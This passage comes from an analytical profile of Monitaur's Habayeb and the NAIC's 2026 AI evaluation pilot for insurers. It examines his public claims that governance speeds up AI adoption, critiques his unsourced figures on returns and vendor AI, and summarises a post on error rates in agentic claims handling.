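After the bulletin, the NAIC developed a set of questionnaires called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool to give regulators a consistent way to ask insurers about AI. Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that trade groups criticised the tool heavily in late 2025, but regulators went ahead with plans for a pilot. By August 2026, regulators had renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, according to the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026).

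Twelve states, including California, Colorado, Connecticut and Florida, joined the pilot, which began in March 2026. Some used the questions in examinations they had already planned, and others sent them out separately. The supplement is not a product certification or a new insurance law, according to Coverager's *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group*. A seller of software for claims letters, which like Monitaur has a commercial interest in the subject, wrote that article and ended it by promoting its product.

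The supplement has four parts. An insurer first counts its AI systems and models in areas such as underwriting, claims and marketing, and says which affect consumers directly or could materially affect its finances. If the answers raise concerns, the regulator can ask about the insurer's AI programme, its high-risk models and the data they use. In the summary of changes to the NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, staff explained that existing handbooks, not the supplement, would guide regulators in choosing which insurers to question.

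Two questions in the fifth draft, from August 2026, resemble Monitaur's proposals of 2023. Regulators would ask whether someone independent of the developers validates and tests a system, and how the insurer tests systems it buys. Independent validation is a common idea in risk management, so the resemblance is weak evidence of Monitaur's influence. The NAIC said the questions created no new requirements, but insurers that expect to answer them have good reason to prepare.

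The argument about what counts as a model also resumed. In the fifth draft, regulators treated generalized linear models as a form of machine learning. Insurers have long used these fairly simple statistical models, for example to estimate how a driver's age affects the chance of an accident. In September, Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported that the NAIC was broadening the pilot. The broader scope is closer to the wide definition Monitaur had wanted than to NAMIC's narrower one.

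Regulators are also considering rules for the companies that sell data and models to insurers. An NAIC group published a proposed framework in December 2025, according to Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Fall Meeting Update* (2025), and was still discussing revisions in March 2026. If states adopt such a framework, a small insurer would no longer have to rely only on its own bargaining power with a large supplier.

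The NAIC planned to consider a final version of the supplement at its Fall meeting, scheduled for 14 to 17 November in Dallas (*2026 Fall National Meeting*, 2026). It is unconfirmed whether the NAIC adopted the supplement there. Connecticut, one of the pilot states, wants to go further. It has proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims, and would require insurers to have a way to halt unauthorized actions by AI (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*).

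## Talks, articles and interviews, 2021 to 2026

Habayeb has made much the same case in public for years, mostly to people who work in insurance. He says that governance helps a company adopt AI faster, that responsible AI is a business problem as well as a technical one, and, more recently, that regulators want proof companies follow their own policies. His earliest clearly dated interview was with SiliconANGLE in April 2022, for a general business technology audience, though several others are undated.

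### Early podcasts and a video

Habayeb gave an interview to the Insurtech Leadership Podcast, which Joshua Hollander hosts for executives in insurance and insurance technology. The episode is undated but is probably from 2023 or earlier, because its notes describe Monitaur's business partly as "ML assurance", a term from the company's early years.

Habayeb named two signs that an insurer is ready for responsible AI. It believes in building the necessary software early, and it wants to run the whole company more ethically. These attitudes would help a salesperson spot a likely customer, but an insurer could have both and still not know how many models it uses. Habayeb later gave more practical advice, telling the consultant Miguel Edwards that a company should write policies and get an overview of its AI before it thinks about software.

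In *Decision Making*, an undated podcast episode from the law firm Bricker Graydon, Habayeb explains to Greg Lestini how Monitaur gets risk departments to work with the teams that build models. The audience was probably the firm's clients. Habayeb has also been a guest on The AI Fundamentalists, the podcast Clark co-hosts, where colleagues would have asked the questions.

*Creating Trust, Visibility in Insurance with AI* is a 37-minute video interview by Elizabeth Blosfield for Carrier Management, a magazine for insurance executives. Habayeb talked about regulatory hurdles, how AI could improve insurance, and bringing more people into the industry. The video is undated but may be a recording of the interview the magazine published in March 2023, which covered some of the same topics.

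### Insurers as judges of other companies' AI

Habayeb made his most ambitious argument in a June 2023 Carrier Management article, where he wrote that AI's success "flows through insurance". He traced the history of insurance from merchants who pooled money to protect one another's ships to the policies behind today's highways, aircraft and medical devices. He argued that AI will spread as earlier technologies did, when somebody agrees to cover its losses, and that insurers agree more readily when the customer has reduced the risk.

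Insurers therefore have two reasons to govern their own AI well: it is good business practice, and it prepares them to evaluate and "backstop" AI at other companies. Habayeb wanted insurance to lead every other industry in showing what responsible AI looks like.

The argument is partly convincing. An insurer that has tested its own claims model knows which records to ask for when a hospital wants cover for a diagnostic model, and it has probably seen how a model can go wrong after launch. But to set a price, it also needs to know how often such models fail and what the failures cost, and its own governance programme will not supply those figures. Many customers may also depend on the same underlying model, in which case one fault could bring claims from all of them at once.

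The market has not clearly moved the way Habayeb hoped. A May 2026 article shared in Monitaur's *AI Governance Newsletter* (2026) warned that insurers were increasingly signalling that they might exclude AI losses unless a customer bought specific cover. The mention of specific cover suggests that exclusions could be a first step towards a separate market for AI insurance, but they could also mean that insurers don't yet trust their ability to judge the risk. Nothing so far shows that the carriers with the best internal governance are the ones offering to insure other people's AI.

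Habayeb wrote in the article that "during our company's journey, we found the insurance industry", which is further evidence that Monitaur came to insurance gradually.

### Responsible AI as a business problem

Alex Bond recorded *Keeping AI Honest Is A Full Time Job*, an episode of The Leadership in Insurance Podcast, with Habayeb at the InsureTech Connect conference in Las Vegas. The episode's artwork is time-stamped 27 November 2023, so they probably recorded it at that autumn's conference. The episode's theme was that responsible AI is "a business problem, not just a tech problem."

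This modest version of the claim is hard to dispute. A data scientist can measure how often a claims model underpays, but somebody in the business has to decide how much underpayment is too much, who is responsible for it, and whether to use the model at all. Insurers are used to this division of labour. Habayeb pointed out to Edwards that actuaries have been building models for the industry all along, and that insurers already use those models to make important decisions.

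The claim also suits Monitaur, because it makes the risk officer and the chief executive buyers alongside the data science team. But it can be taken too far. If a model performs badly on applicants over 80 because it was trained on very few of them, clear responsibilities will help the company notice the problem, but somebody still has to find better data or restrict the model's use.

### Governance and returns on AI

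Habayeb most often argues that governance speeds AI up. InsureTech Connect listed him as the speaker for a session in Las Vegas on 15 October 2025 about AI governance as a "Key Differentiator and Strategic Enabler" for carriers and vendors. It placed the session on the exhibition floor and labelled it "Presented by Monitaur", so this was probably a sponsored slot aimed at the insurers and technology companies attending.

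Marissa Buckley also interviewed him on the conference's Live@ITC stage. According to the summary in Monitaur's *Governance as a roadmap for AI transformation in insurance*, he said customers come mainly because they are excited about what AI could do for the business, such as making claims handling more efficient. Compliance also motivates them, but it becomes "table stakes", the minimum needed to take part.

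Buckley noted that insurance is unusual because a company sells its product before it knows what the product will cost. Habayeb replied that governance reduces uncertainty and helps insurers estimate risk. His claim holds for uncertainty about whether a pricing model is working as intended, which good controls can reduce, but not for uncertainty about how many hurricanes will arrive next year.

He explained the mechanism more fully to Edwards in an interview aimed at insurers' chief information officers. In *CIO chat*, Monitaur's write-up of the interview, he says that better structure helps a company decide which AI projects come first, get people to agree on them, and measure whether they worked. He adds that common rules let head office give business units more control over their own projects, and that junior staff, who often deploy high-stakes systems, get a better idea of "what good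 looks like". The interview is undated, but it is probably one of his later ones, because Monitaur featured it as new in February 2026 and his description of the software matches the current product.

These are sensible reasons to expect a benefit, at least for high-risk models. Without agreed rules, a cautious insurer may leave a promising underwriting model in testing for years because nobody knows who can approve it. Requiring the same approvals for a low-risk tool could simply delay it. So the claim depends on the company matching its controls to the risk, as Habayeb recommends.

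According to the write-up, Habayeb had noticed that companies with more advanced AI governance get "2 to 3x better" returns on their AI investments. Monitaur repeated this as fact in its February 2026 newsletter. Neither text cites a study, gives the number of companies involved, or defines "advanced" or "return", so the figure could come from a survey, Monitaur's customers or Habayeb's general impression.

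Even an accurate figure might show only a correlation, because well-run companies tend to do many things well. In a hypothetical group of 100 insurers, the 50 that are well run earn a 30 percent return on AI and the other 50 earn 5 percent, and governance has no effect on either return. Forty of the well-run insurers have advanced governance, compared with ten of the others. Insurers with advanced governance then earn an average return of 25 percent, which is 2.5 times the 10 percent average for those without it and in the middle of Habayeb's range.

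Higher returns could also lead to more governance, since a company whose first AI projects make money has more to spend on governing the next ones. A better test would track similar business units within one insurer as they adopted the same controls at different times, and check whether returns rose after each adoption. Monitaur would be well placed to run this test because it has access to customers.

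The best available survey, Grant Thornton's 2026 AI Impact Survey, gives the claim mixed support. As Monitaur relayed it, 52 percent of insurers reported revenue growth from AI, but only 24 percent were very confident of passing an independent governance review within 90 days. If the same insurers answered both questions, at least 28 percent reported growth without being very confident of passing. Insurers can evidently gain something from AI without strong governance, though strong governance might still increase the gain.

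The same survey found that 44 percent of insurance executives said governance or compliance challenges had contributed to an AI project's failure or disappointing results. Habayeb could take this as evidence that weak governance ruins projects, but the wording is equally consistent with compliance itself ruining them.

### AI inside suppliers' products

In the Live@ITC interview, Habayeb also repeated his advice to govern AI whether it is bought or built. The interview included a second unsourced figure, which Monitaur published in two forms.

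In the December 2025 issue of Monitaur's *AI Governance Newsletter*, Habayeb cites "some data" for a forecast that 85 to 90 percent of vendors will be selling products with AI in them by 2027. Monitaur's write-up of the same interview instead gives 85 to 90 percent as the forecast share of "embedded AI in the systems they buy from vendors" by the end of 2026. Readers could easily take the second version to mean that nearly all of a carrier's AI will come from vendors.

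The two versions differ a lot. A carrier might have 20 suppliers, 18 of which each put one AI feature in their products, and 60 models it built itself. Ninety percent of its suppliers would use AI, but only 18 of its 78 AI systems, or 23 percent, would come from suppliers. Habayeb's own version is safer to quote and is believable, because software companies have been adding AI to their products quickly. He didn't say whose data it was, and Monitaur cited no source for either version.

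The write-up also stated his conclusion more strongly. In the newsletter, he says a carrier's biggest AI risk is "not only what you're building" but also how it deals with vendors. In the write-up, the biggest risk "isn't the AI they build". Neither version of the figure could establish where the biggest risk lies, because counting products doesn't measure harm. Eighteen meeting-scheduling tools from vendors would matter less than one faulty pricing model built in-house. Habayeb's advice to rate each system as high, medium or low risk is more useful than the statistic.

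### Proof for regulators

Habayeb told the same Las Vegas audience that regulators had begun to look at how companies "do what they say they do". He said regulators were preparing to ask about AI during financial examinations, in which a state checks that an insurer can pay its claims, and would want a "package of proof".

This was a good forecast. In February 2026, Rodriguez reported in *NAIC targets March launch for AI evaluation pilot* that the NAIC wanted to test whether its new questionnaire could show how insurers apply governance standards in practice. The pilot started the next month.

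Habayeb responded to the pilot in *NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot*, a first-person Monitaur post for insurers that the company promoted in its April newsletter. It is his only signed article from 2026 with a clear date. He was optimistic, mainly because a common set of questions would make examinations more predictable. He wrote that most of what regulators were asking about, such as a clear policy and a defined role for the board, was "fundamentally good business" anyway.

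He had three doubts. The data questions required so much detail on sources and quality checks that insurers and regulators might do a lot of work for little benefit. Nobody had settled whether regulators would examine suppliers directly, or whether they had the staff to do it. And each state could change the questions, which would weaken the consistency he liked. The first doubt deserves some extra weight because heavy documentation demands would probably help Monitaur's sales.

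Habayeb also warned insurers against considering only the risks from systems that affect customers directly, because regulators care about systems that could damage an insurer's finances too. A model that estimates future claims, for example, could leave the company short of money even though no customer sees its output. He told insurers to list all their AI, including older kinds, and ended the post by offering Monitaur's platform for the job.

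Monitaur's *The NAIC AI Evaluation Tool Pilot Closes Next Month*, an unsigned post from August 2026, develops the point about proof. It contrasts describing governance through policies with demonstrating it through evidence, such as the tests an insurer ran before launch or cases in which an employee changed or stopped an AI's output. Monitaur took this distinction from an NAIC session whose main speaker came from the rating agency AM Best, so it is weaker evidence of what regulators want than the questionnaire is.

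The general claim holds up well, but an insurer can follow a weak policy perfectly and produce excellent proof that it did. Regulators still have to ask whether the policy is good.

Monitaur listed nine upcoming industry events in its newsletters from January to May 2026, including Insurtech NY and Insurtech Insights USA, but did not say whether Habayeb would speak at any of them. No 2026 conference talk by him is confirmed.

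### The risks he talks about

Habayeb's appearances deal with ordinary failures of AI in business: biased decisions, poorly performing models, systems nobody can explain, suppliers' AI that an insurer cannot properly check, and, in 2026, threats to an insurer's solvency. He has made no known public statement about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, or about risks from AI much more capable than today's. His hosts generally wanted to talk about insurance, and his views on both subjects are unknown.

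Monitaur comes closest to the subject in *The Governance Gap in Agentic AI*, an unsigned post from spring 2026. An agent handling a claim might look up the policy, check for fraud, calculate a settlement and start the payment, with each step relying on the one before. If each of ten steps is right 95 percent of the time, all ten will be right only about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

Monitaur concludes that such a system is wrong four times in ten. This assumes that mistakes are independent, that any one of them makes the result wrong, and that no later step corrects it. If checks along the way corrected half the mistakes, about 78 percent of claims would come out right. Monitaur, which sells products for testing and monitoring, recommends testing the whole sequence before launch, including attempts to manipulate the agent, and then monitoring it in use.
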